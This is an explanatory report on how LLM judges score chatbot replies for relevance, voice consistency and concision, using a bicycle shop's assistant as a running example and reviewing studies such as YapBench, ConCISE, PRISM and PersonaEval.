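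| Serves the goal | Does nothing towards the customer's stated goal | Helps, but omits an available step that the goal needs | Gives the customer a workable next step |
| Stays on the subject | Mostly unrelated material | One unrelated remark | No unrelated material |

Repeating that the tyre fits is padding, which belongs under concision, while the helmet offer belongs under acknowledged uncertainty. If the shop is willing to score only one of the four criteria, relevance is probably the best choice, because a judge can check it question by question.

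Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split relevance for search results in a similar way. A judge scores each passage from 0 to 3 for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, in separate requests, and a further step combines the four scores into one label. The split improved the ranking of search systems, but combining the scores can lose some of the benefit. Under one of the rules they tested, a total from 7 to 9 earns the label 2, which is meant for passages that contain some answer. A passage that scores 0 for exactness and 3 for everything else totals 9, so it gets that label even though it doesn't answer the query.

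The criteria also don't transfer directly to conversation. Contextual fit rewards useful background, which may help a person searching the web but probably isn't what a customer with a split tyre wants.

### Correctness, completeness and helpfulness

A false answer can be fully relevant. If the 700x32 doesn't fit, "Yes, it fits, and our van could bring it tomorrow" still responds to both questions. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5 judged separately whether replies were on topic and how good they were. It wrote that one reply "stays focused on the user's issue but misdiagnoses the root cause". One of the researchers compared pairs of replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about which was more on topic in 75 of 80 cases, and about which was better in 74. Raw agreement was high, but a check by one member of the research team isn't independent.

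Completeness is harder to separate from relevance. The reply "Yes, it fits" contains nothing irrelevant, but it doesn't answer the question about delivery. The shop's first criterion deliberately counts that omission as a fault, so it measures relevance and completeness together. This is defensible as long as everyone who reads the score knows that it covers both.

Even a judge with separate criteria may not distinguish between the qualities they describe. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that its scores for correctness, completeness and style largely reflected one underlying factor. Each score's loading on that factor, which is roughly its correlation with the factor, was between 0.80 and 0.84.

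Helpfulness depends on the particular user, so a relevant response may not be useful. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) gives the example of a film recommendation in the right genre with a lead actor the user dislikes.

A clarifying question can be more relevant than an answer. If the customer hasn't said which rim the bicycle has, "Yes, it fits" is a guess, while "What width is printed on your rim?" asks for information needed to answer correctly. A judge that checks only for an answer would score the guess higher, so the anchor for a 1 must explicitly allow clarifying questions. It must also limit them to details the answer depends on, or an assistant could score well by asking questions indefinitely.

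### Do raters confuse relevance with coherence?

In ratings of news summaries, coherence means that the sentences fit together logically, and relevance means that the summary selects the important content. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings that three experts gave to summaries from 17 systems. Each expert's coherence and relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.71. The correlation between different experts' coherence ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.69 to 0.81. The first expert's coherence ratings correlated more closely with their own relevance ratings (0.71) than with the third expert's coherence ratings (0.69).

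Similarly, a GPT-4 judge's coherence scores correlated more strongly with the experts' relevance ratings (0.75) than with their coherence ratings (0.65).

Coherence and relevance ratings may move together because a system that writes coherent summaries is also better at choosing what to include, so the correlation doesn't prove that anybody confused the two. Xiao and colleagues could still separate four qualities statistically, although coherence and relevance were closely related. A better test changes one quality of a text and keeps the others the same.

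Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran such a test with 18 kinds of edit on up to 1,000 texts. When an edit made a text contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for coherence by 2.91 points and for fluency by 2.80, though neither quality depends on the source. Swapping sentences, which should damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at detecting real faults but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The study had no criterion called relevance, but its results suggest that a false claim about a tyre could easily lower a relevance score too.

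Hu and colleagues also told the judges to rely only on the given criterion, which brought slight and unstable improvements. Scoring each trait in a separate request may work better. This halved the halo effect in the essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters*.

The judge models in these tests of summaries are old. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the same collection of summaries to test 17 small open-weight judges. The researchers predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's severity and the severity of the criterion. They called a case hard for people if people's ratings of it were further from the predictions than their ratings of the median case. They defined hard cases for the judges in the same way.

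| | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |

Coherence was hard for the judges much less often than it was for people. The method gives each summary a single quality value for all criteria, so this result could mean that a judge's coherence score mostly follows its general impression of the summary. It could also mean that the judges' scores agreed with one another more than people's did. The study therefore doesn't settle whether newer judges blend coherence with relevance.

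Agreement between judges doesn't show that a score measures relevance either. In *RECOM* (2026), three judges scored 10,000 replies to Reddit questions for relevancy, and their agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters. They could have agreed that closely because they shared a mistaken idea of relevance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) illustrates the risk by testing how seven judges respond to small edits to texts. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts steady when an edit shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for responding when it should.

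The shop can run a small version of this test with its own replies. If it deletes the helmet sentence from the fourth reply, the relevance score should rise and the other three scores should stay the same.

### The 2025 dialogue-evaluation challenge

Relevance was one of ten qualities of whole conversations in the competition that Elizabeth and colleagues entered, part of the Dialog System Technology Challenge. The others were empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that students talked to one of six chatbots for about 15 turns on a set topic, such as finding an apartment, and then filled in a survey. This produced 120 test conversations.

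Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline was Llama-3-8B, which scored all ten qualities from one prompt. Two teams competed against it. The table gives the rank correlations with human ratings for overall quality and the qualities closest to relevance.

| | Baseline | Elizabeth and colleagues | Other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
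| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Overall quality | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average size over all ten, ignoring signs | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

These results are poor. With 120 conversations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.18 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and for relevance, only the baseline's did. If negative correlations counted against a system, the averages would be 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09, and the two teams would swap places.

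Small models explain some of this, but the people and the judges were also answering different questions. Under the students' definition, a relevant response addressed the context or query with pertinent, directly applicable information. Judges given the baseline prompt had to decide whether all of the chatbot's responses were relevant given the prior context. Under Elizabeth and colleagues' prompt, answers were relevant if they were "related or useful" to the discussion, which adds helpfulness to the criterion.

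The definitions of related qualities also varied or overlapped. For the students, proactivity meant moving the conversation appropriately along different topics, which a strict judge of relevance might penalise, whereas the baseline prompt defined it as anticipating the user's needs. The baseline prompt also defined both skill and talent as providing "accurate and relevant information", so relevance was part of three of the ten scores.

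The human ratings may also be flawed. Elizabeth and colleagues trained a separate regression model whose relevance scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79 on validation data and −0.10 on the test set. They suspect overfitting and note that the scales were inconsistent. Most relevance ratings in the earlier data were between 6 and 10, although the official range was 0 to 100. If the few high numbers came mainly from one batch of conversations, the model could have done well on the validation data by recognising the batch.

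It isn't clear who did the rating. The organisers describe students rating their own conversations, but Elizabeth and colleagues understood the raters to be crowd workers or laboratory staff. This matters for relevance because an outsider has to infer what a participant wanted from the conversation, which the participant already knows.

### What the judge must see

Siro and colleagues studied how much background people outside a conversation need to judge relevance. They gave crowd workers different amounts of background on 40 conversations and asked whether the film recommendations matched the user's request and preferences.

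| Background shown with the exchange | Agreement on relevance (kappa) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Some earlier turns | 0.61 |
| All earlier turns | 0.70 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 |
| The user's own first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 |

Raters who were given no background also gave higher scores, apparently because they had no evidence against the recommendation. A shop that sends its judge only the last exchange might therefore get relevance scores that are too high as well as noisy. Adding the customer's own words seems to work better than adding a model's paraphrase, and they are much shorter than the whole conversation. However, users in this dataset rarely changed their minds. If the shop's customer postpones the tour halfway through, the first message becomes misleading.

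Context affects model judges as well as these human raters. Elizabeth and colleagues gave model judges the beginning, the end, a summary or the whole of each conversation. On average, the choice of context changed the correlation with human ratings slightly more than the choice of model did.

For the shop, a sensible judge prompt would include the customer's stated goal, any later change to it, the earlier turns and the delivery records. The judge prompt in *Drift No More?* (2025) also provides ample context, including the user's goal, profile and full history. But its description of a score of 3 covers both omitting important details and adding irrelevant ones, so even with that context, a 3 doesn't show which fault the judge found.

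The shop should usually hide what came after the reply from the judge. The customer's next message shows whether the reply helped, which the assistant couldn't have known when it answered. Siro and colleagues withheld that message from raters of relevance and showed it to raters of usefulness. When the usefulness raters also saw the full history, their agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.56, because the user's reaction sometimes conflicted with the user's earlier messages.

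### Scoring a turn or a whole conversation

A turn score rates one reply given the conversation so far, so high scores on every turn don't guarantee a good conversation. Suppose a customer who leaves on Friday asks five questions, about a tyre's tread, colour, weight, price and puncture protection. The assistant answers each one but never mentions that the tyre can't arrive in time. Every reply scores 1 for responding to the request, but the conversation doesn't meet the customer's need. In another conversation, the assistant misreads the first question, corrects itself and books a van to deliver the tyre. This customer gets it, although the five replies score 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a lower average of 0.8.

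Averaging also makes a single fault harder to detect in a long conversation. One ignored question lowers the average by 0.2 when there are five replies but only 0.05 when there are twenty. Using the lowest turn score avoids this, but it penalizes one fault as heavily as twenty.

The two main prompts in the competition differed in this way. The baseline tested whether *all* responses were relevant, while Elizabeth and colleagues used a scale from "often irrelevant" to "always relevant". A conversation with one irrelevant reply in fifteen would fail the baseline test but score well on the scale.

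Asking a judge for an impression of the whole conversation isn't a dependable alternative. King and Flanigan's judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* agreed only moderately with people about coherence. In *StoryMI* (2026), judges' coherence ratings of therapy conversations had almost no correlation with human ratings. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.36, for whether a conversation made progress.

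A more concrete question would probably help. *DocTalk* (2025) uses 73 shopping conversations in which people labelled one to three intents that the reply had to address. The shop could extend this to whole conversations by listing what each customer wanted, such as a tyre that fits and delivery before Friday. The judge would then check each item against the transcript, and scores for individual replies would help staff find the one where the conversation went wrong.

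## What does a voice consistency score measure?

A reply can score well on relevance and still sound as if another business wrote it. Voice is the way of writing that a reader would recognise across replies on different subjects. It consists of word choice ("fits" or "is compatible"), register (formality), stance (attitude towards the reader) and habits of phrasing, such as short sentences.

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) breaks down the style of fictional characters in a similar way. Its method records a character's typical words and punctuation, takes six measurements of sentence structure, and estimates tendencies such as emotional tone. Some of the measurements, such as the share of lines that are questions or commands, don't need a judge, so the bicycle shop could use a simple program to check whether its assistant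 had started giving customers more commands.

### Voice, facts and quality

Researchers usually study voice as part of persona consistency, which also covers facts about a character. An assistant that claims ten years' experience in one reply and two in the next has contradicted itself, but its voice may be the same in both. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores role-playing models separately for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for staying in character. Even its style criterion is broader than voice, because it covers the character's values as well as tone.

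The shop shouldn't copy the criterion for staying in character, which deducts points when a model mentions being a language model. That is reasonable when the model is playing a vampire in a story, but a shop assistant should be able to tell a customer that it is software without losing marks for voice.

Voice consistency is also separate from quality. An assistant that always writes like "Dimensional compatibility is confirmed. Delivery confirmation is pending" has a perfectly consistent but bad voice. Keeping to a voice may even reduce quality, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models assigned a character generally followed instructions less well than the same models without one.

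### What the judge compares each reply with

To score consistency, a judge needs something to compare the reply with. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three comparisons for models that play patients, students and chat partners. In the formulas below, J is the judge's verdict (1 for consistent, 0 for inconsistent), T is the number of replies, and r₁ to r_T are the replies.

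The first, prompt-to-line consistency, compares each reply with the written profile, P, and averages the verdicts:

(1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones. A reply counts as consistent only if it is consistent with every one of them, so the formula takes the lowest verdict for each reply after the first:

(1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Q&A consistency repeats a fixed set of K questions after every turn. The judge compares the answer that the profile gives to each question, aₖ, with the answer that the conversation so far suggests, âₜₖ:

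(1/(TK)) × ΣΣ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The first two can give very different results. Suppose the shop's profile asks for a friendly, plain voice, and the assistant writes five replies. If the judge makes no mistakes, the scores are:

| The five replies | Against the profile | Against earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| All friendly and plain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the last is stiff | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Only the first is stiff | 0.80 | 0.00 |
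| All stiff | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A score that compares replies with each other penalizes one lapse harshly, because a stiff first reply makes every later reply inconsistent with it. It also gives five stiff replies full marks because they match. Similarly, a small Gemma model playing students with set learning preferences scored 0.93 for consistency with its earlier lines but only 0.51 for consistency with the student profile.

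Repeated questions are the least direct test of voice. Abdulhai and colleagues designed them to detect changes of belief, such as when a patient who is supposed to avoid crowds starts looking forward to large parties. The shop could ask the judge, "Does the assistant explain technical terms?" But the judge answers from the whole conversation so far, so a single lapse might not change the answer.

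The profile is the best reference for the shop because it records the voice the owner chose. It also helps detect gradual drift, which a judge could miss if it compared each reply only with the one before. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters for over 100 rounds. The models' style scores fell over time, and their replies became more like those of the same models without a character. The scores fell more when users set the models tasks than when users interviewed them about the character. Few customers will write 100 messages, but the shop should still check the last replies in its longest conversations separately.

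### How well the three comparisons matched human ratings

To validate their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, Abdulhai and colleagues had 30 annotators rate 75 items from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). They counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and calculated how often the judge agreed:

| Comparison | Open conversation | Teaching | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the profile | 74.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
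| With earlier lines | 94.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Through repeated questions | 49.6% | 71.9% | 78.2% |

Two annotators agreed 71% to 75% of the time on the three tasks. The paper concludes that the judge is more reliable than the human raters, but a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another by giving the most common answer. If the items were divided equally among the nine combinations, each figure in the table is based on only about eight items.

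The kappa values are also inconsistent. For repeated questions in open conversation, the paper reports a kappa of 0.504 and raw agreement of 49.6%. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement on the same ratings, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The average kappa is 0.400 in the text but 0.552 in the table. The results suggest that comparing replies with a profile or with earlier lines works better than asking repeated questions, but they don't show how well the judge assesses voice, because the ratings also covered facts and behaviour.

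### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

A judge that attributes a line to the wrong speaker could mark the assistant down for a customer's rudeness. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify speakers in *PersonaEval*, a set of two-line exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos. Each item named the first speaker, and the model had to choose the second from four or five candidates with written descriptions. In the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates had descriptions similar to the correct speaker's. The researchers removed very short lines and items that were easy for another model, Qwen-max, leaving 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

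The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty people averaged 90.8%, but on different items, with each person answering 50 questions drawn only from those that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because the people had the harder items. But an item that a model gets wrong may be easy for a person. A model can be confidently wrong because it missed an obvious clue, whereas an item with too little information should leave models and people equally unsure. Human accuracy on the full set could therefore be lower than 90.8%.

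One of the examples contains obvious clues to who is speaking. Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the next speaker addresses Harry by name. The speaker is Ron, but Gemini overlooked these clues and gave Hermione a probability of 0.75 and Ron only 0.10, partly because the measured tone seemed unlike Ron.

Two versions of ByteDance's Doubao model trained to play characters were worse at recognising characters than the general versions they came from. Models that reason at length before answering tended to do well.

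These are 2025 models, and much stronger ones now exist. The shop can also avoid the problem. Its software knows who wrote each message, so it should label every turn in the judge's prompt with its author, including turns by staff who take over from the assistant.

### Replacing one persona score with three

Like other holistic scores, a single persona score doesn't show why a reply lost marks. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PRISM, a method that scores three dimensions separately. Task framing is the purpose the reply implies for the exchange. Voice covers the other two, interpersonal stance (the reply's attitude to the other person) and linguistic style (its wording).

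For each dimension, the judge model considers three labels: the reply fits the persona, it is mixed or unclear, or it goes against the persona. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each label, rescales the three so that they add up to 1, and keeps the probability of a fit, q. The final score is the average:

S = (q_task + q_stance + q_style) / 3

If one of the shop's replies gets 0.9 for task framing, 0.8 for stance and 0.1 for style, its overall score is 0.6, and staff can see that the problem is the wording.

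The researchers compared PRISM with judges that gave a single score from 1 to 5. Each test consisted of groups of replies, with one reply that fitted its persona and one or more mismatches. The easiest mismatches involved opposite traits, such as high and low agreeableness. Harder ones involved different traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and a third test used characters such as Pinocchio. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5 as the judge. Strict accuracy is the share of groups in which the fitting reply outscored every mismatch. Overall ranking is the chance that a fitting reply outscores a mismatch when both are picked at random from the whole test, with ties counting as half.

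| Test | Strict accuracy, single score | Strict accuracy, PRISM | Overall ranking, single score | Overall ranking, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite traits | 77.8% | 97.6% | 86.1% | 96.3% |
| Different traits | 36.5% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| Characters | 49.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

Strict accuracy, which rose from 78% to 98% in the test of opposite traits, exaggerates the improvement because it counts a tie as a failure, and a judge with only five possible scores often gives ties. The published figures imply that the single-score judge tied on 16% of pairs and chose wrongly on 6%. PRISM still did better, with no ties and wrong choices on 2.4% of pairs.

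The evidence for PRISM is mixed on overall ranking, which matters more to a shop that applies one pass mark to all its conversations. In the character test, PRISM gained less than a point with Qwen2.5. With Mistral, it scored 78.9%, compared with 83.9% for a single-score judge whose prompt only suggested considering the three dimensions. In all three tests, GPT-5.4 with a single score also ranked replies better overall than PRISM with Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues didn't run PRISM on GPT-5.4 because the method needs the model's label probabilities, so it mainly suits open-weight models.

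Averaging the three dimensions didn't always help either. In the character test, style alone had a strict accuracy of 79% with Llama and 80% with Mistral, while the average had 75% and 70%. A voice score probably doesn't need task framing.

To check the separate scores, three people labelled 450 replies on each dimension. In 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the test, PRISM's lowest-scoring dimension was one that people had also marked as wrong. This is accurate enough to show staff where to look first, though they would still have to read the reply.

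### Agreement with people on style and role-play

There is little direct evidence on how well model judges score voice. In *Persistent Personas?*, one of the researchers rated 50 lines of dialogue on five-point scales. The model judge gave the same score 64% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for exact agreement runs from about 51% to 77%. These figures combine style with knowledge and staying in character, so agreement on style alone could be higher or lower.

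Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, had five people choose the better role-play conversation in each of 200 pairs. When all five agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, made the same choice 73.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell as agreement among the people fell. This is a modest result for the clearest cases, since guessing would succeed about half the time. The choice also depended on the role-play as a whole, and voice is only part of that.

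Ye and colleagues took 50 conversations with five possible replies each and compared how model judges scored the replies separately and as a group. Group scoring raised the correlation with human scores by 15% to 25%, depending on the judge. The shop has only one reply to score, but few-shot examples that the owner has approved might give the judge a similar point of comparison, although the study didn't test this.

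A model judge can also score caricature as a consistent voice. Zhu had several systems rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the style of fictional characters. GLM-4.7 tended to fill its versions with the characters' typical words. For example, it turned a sentence about weekend training into one about alchemy and a contract. The judge, DeepSeek V3, gave GLM-4.7 an average of 4.92 out of 5 for persona and 4.46 for preserving meaning, but people gave it 3.24 for meaning.

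The human raters were affected by this too. They rated GLM-4.7's versions the most natural of the three systems they compared, at 3.02 out of 5, although the instructions defined naturalness as expression without forced catchphrases. Comparing the judge with human labels might therefore not reveal the problem. If the shop's profile lists "Happy riding!" as a typical phrase, the judge may reward an assistant that adds it to every reply. A profile that describes how the assistant writes would be safer than one that lists its typical phrases.

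### Anchors for the shop's voice

The shop's original anchors asked for a "friendly and plain" voice but didn't settle whether a plain reply with no greeting is friendly. More specific anchors could separate wording, stance and phrasing:

| | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Officialese or unexplained technical terms in most sentences | One or two such lapses | Everyday words, plus technical terms that the reply explains or the customer used first |
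| Stance | Cold, pushy, or light-hearted about harm | Courteous, but too solemn for a routine question or too breezy for a serious one | Courteous, without pressure, in a tone that suits what the customer has just written; no greeting needed |
| Phrasing | Long or impersonal sentences throughout | Mostly short and direct, with a lapse | Short, direct sentences |

The reply "Yes, that tyre fits your rim. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet" now scores 1 each for wording, phrasing and stance. The reply with "dimensionally compatible" scores 0.5 for wording and 1 each for phrasing and stance. "Buy today or you'll miss your tour!" scores 1 each for wording and phrasing but 0 for stance.

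The shop should keep the three scores separate, because an average of 0.67 could result from slightly stiff language throughout or from sales pressure in perfectly plain words.

### When the tone should change

Suppose a customer writes, "You fitted my brakes on Monday. They failed today and I broke my wrist." The assistant is usually cheerful, and a naive judge with a profile that asks for cheerfulness would expect the same here. A judge that follows the new anchor for stance should score the replies very differently:

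| Reply | Naive judge | New anchor for stance |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, what a bumpy ride! Pop in and we'll sort those brakes in a jiffy!" | 1 | 0 |
| "I'm so sorry you were hurt. Please don't ride the bike. I've asked the workshop manager to call you today." | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Your complaint has been forwarded to the relevant department." | 0 | 0 |

These scores are illustrative, but Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone. Comparing the serious reply with earlier ones would be especially unfair here. If the customer had been chatting happily about tyres until then, the reply would clash with everything the assistant had written.

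Some changes of tone are faults, however. The same researchers wanted to catch simulated patients who went from depressed to cheerful after a few turns of therapy. Unlike the broken wrist, which explains the assistant's change of tone, a few kind words don't explain a sudden recovery. A judge needs the other person's messages to distinguish these cases, so it should abstain from scoring stance when the customer's message is missing.

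The shop's profile should distinguish traits that stay the same from those that depend on the situation. A reply about an injury should still use everyday words and short sentences and avoid sales pressure, but it should leave out jokes, exclamation marks and cheerfulness.

The shop can test the judge by keeping a reply the same and changing only the customer's message. "Pop in and we'll sort those brakes in a jiffy!" suits a customer whose brakes squeak, but its score for stance should fall sharply if the customer has broken a wrist. If the score doesn't fall, the judge is probably rewarding cheerfulness regardless of the situation.

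Staff should deliberately include replies to serious complaints among those they rate. If 2% of conversations involve a serious complaint, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none.

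## What does a concision score measure?

A concise reply contains no words that the reader doesn't need. A short reply isn't necessarily usefully concise, because it may leave out something the reader asked for. If a customer asks whether a tyre fits and whether it will arrive by Thursday, "Yes, it fits" answers only half of the question. Instructions for replacing a brake cable may run to twelve steps and still be concise, if a beginner needs every step.

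The definition mentions the reader because the shop should judge concision by what the customer needs. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an answer with the shortest one that would be correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. An unrequested paragraph on tyre pressure passes the *ConCISE* test if every word carries meaning, even though the customer didn't need it.

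### Counting characters beyond the shortest answer

YapBench, the benchmark that Borisov and colleagues built, measures how much text chatbots add when a very short answer would do. It has 304 English prompts in three categories:

| Category | Prompts | Example | Shortest sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty messages | 60 | "..." | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Simple facts | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
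| One-line code tasks | 118 | Count the lines in file.txt | wc -l file.txt |

The researchers edited each answer down to the shortest form that was still correct and clear. If reviewers kept disagreeing about which form that was, the researchers rewrote or dropped the prompt.

Each reply's score is its excess length in characters:

excess = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the chatbot's reply, without formatting marks, and B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", that answer is "Jupiter", so B is 7 characters.

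| Reply | Length | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 7 | 0 |
| The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter. | 50 | 43 |
| The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter. It is a gas giant. | 69 | 62 |
| Saturn | 6 | 0 |

Answering in a full sentence adds 43 characters, though many readers would find it natural. The wrong answer gets a perfect score because the method doesn't check correctness. Borisov and colleagues argue that nearly any chatbot can answer these questions correctly. That's a reasonable assumption for questions about planets, but it wouldn't be for questions about tyre sizes.

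They take the median excess in each category, so that a few enormous replies don't dominate, and average the three medians with equal weight. The leaderboard has 76 entries, of which 14 are a second run of the same model with its reasoning mode switched on. These six include the lowest and highest scores:

| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
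| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Results differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 added almost nothing to simple facts but wrote at length when the message was unclear. GPT-4o, by contrast, surrounded one-line commands with explanation when answering code questions. When a user sent only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about atomic numbers, baseball and Lewis Carroll before asking what the user had in mind. The shop should therefore look at each kind of message separately, since an assistant that is brief about opening hours might still answer at length when a customer types "help".

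Small differences in rank mean little. GLM-4.7 came fourth with an average of 66, but its margin of error of 41 covers the scores of every model from second to fifteenth place.

Among 57 models with known release dates, Borisov and colleagues found that newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have become wordier. Reasoning modes had no consistent effect. They barely changed the average for Claude Opus 4.5 (97 to 99), halved it for DeepSeek V3.2 (426 to 215) and tripled it for Qwen-Plus (267 to 800).

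The shop could use the same method for opening hours, order status and tyre fit. It should write the shortest answers in its own voice, as full sentences, so that the assistant doesn't lose marks for ordinary courtesy.

### When there is no single shortest answer

Suppose a customer writes, "My chain keeps slipping. What should I do?" One mechanic might think a 40-character invitation to the workshop is enough. Another would explain how to check the chain for wear and adjust the gear cable, which takes 250 characters. A 300-character reply therefore has an excess of 260 or 50 characters, depending on which mechanic's answer the shop adopts. YapBench avoids this problem by leaving such questions out.

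It also leaves out earlier messages, which can change what the reader needs. A reminder of the delivery date helps a customer who asked about it last week but is padding for one who read it a minute ago.

ConCISE, the metric that Ghafari and colleagues propose, needs no reference answer. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes three shorter versions of the reply: a paraphrased summary, a selection of its most relevant sentences, and a pruned copy without inessential words.
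2. In another request, a model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places.
3. A program counts the words and averages the share that the three versions keep.

If the reply has A words and the versions have P, S and R words, the score is

ConCISE = (P/A + S/A + R/A) / 3

The paper defines its symbols ambiguously. Reading the score as the share of words removed contradicts the results, because padded answers would then score highest. The paper also doesn't explain how a failed check in the second step affects the score.

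The shop's earlier reply has 22 words: "Good news! The 700x32 is dimensionally compatible with your rim, and it will arrive on Thursday. So you'll have it by Thursday." A model might paraphrase it as "The 700x32 fits your rim and will arrive on Thursday" (10 words), select only the middle sentence (14 words), and prune the full reply to "700x32 compatible with rim, will arrive Thursday" (7 words). The score is (10 + 14 + 7)/(3 × 22), or 0.47.

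The 12-word reply "Yes, that tyre fits your rim. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet" would score 0.69 if its three versions had 6, 12 and 7 words. The reply contains no padding, but it scores below 1 because a model can compress almost any ordinary prose into something like a telegram. A score of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the reply is waste, but the scores are useful for comparing replies.

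Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions from 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a padded version of each answer, and three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which of four models wrote the shorter versions. When a model rated concision directly from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In pairwise comparisons, ConCISE agreed with people 90% to 94% of the time, while a model asked directly which answer was more concise agreed only 39% of the time.

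This is good evidence against asking for a bare number, at least with those models and prompts. It is weaker evidence for ConCISE, because the instructions required the padded answers to be notably longer than the originals. Choosing the answer with fewer words might have worked about as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also acknowledge that what counts as essential depends on the field. A bank's legally required disclosure can look redundant, and so could the shop's advice not to ride a bicycle with faulty brakes.

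### Where length bias comes from

Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer replies higher when the extra text adds nothing. It can distort any criterion, but it distorts concision most, because padding should lower that score.

One likely source of a judge model's preference for longer replies is the human choices that developers use to train chat models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the replies people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, although length alone couldn't predict their choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which training greatly amplified a slight preference like this.

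A judge can also favour short replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a reply, on solutions to maths problems. A DeBERTa model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only about half the time when it was concise. A newer model based on Llama chose correctly 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. A developer who assumes that every judge favours long replies might therefore correct for length in the wrong direction.

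Longer replies can also score higher for good reasons. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to medical questions. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale with a maximum of 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. But the detailed answers also contained more medical content, so this figure doesn't measure bias toward length.

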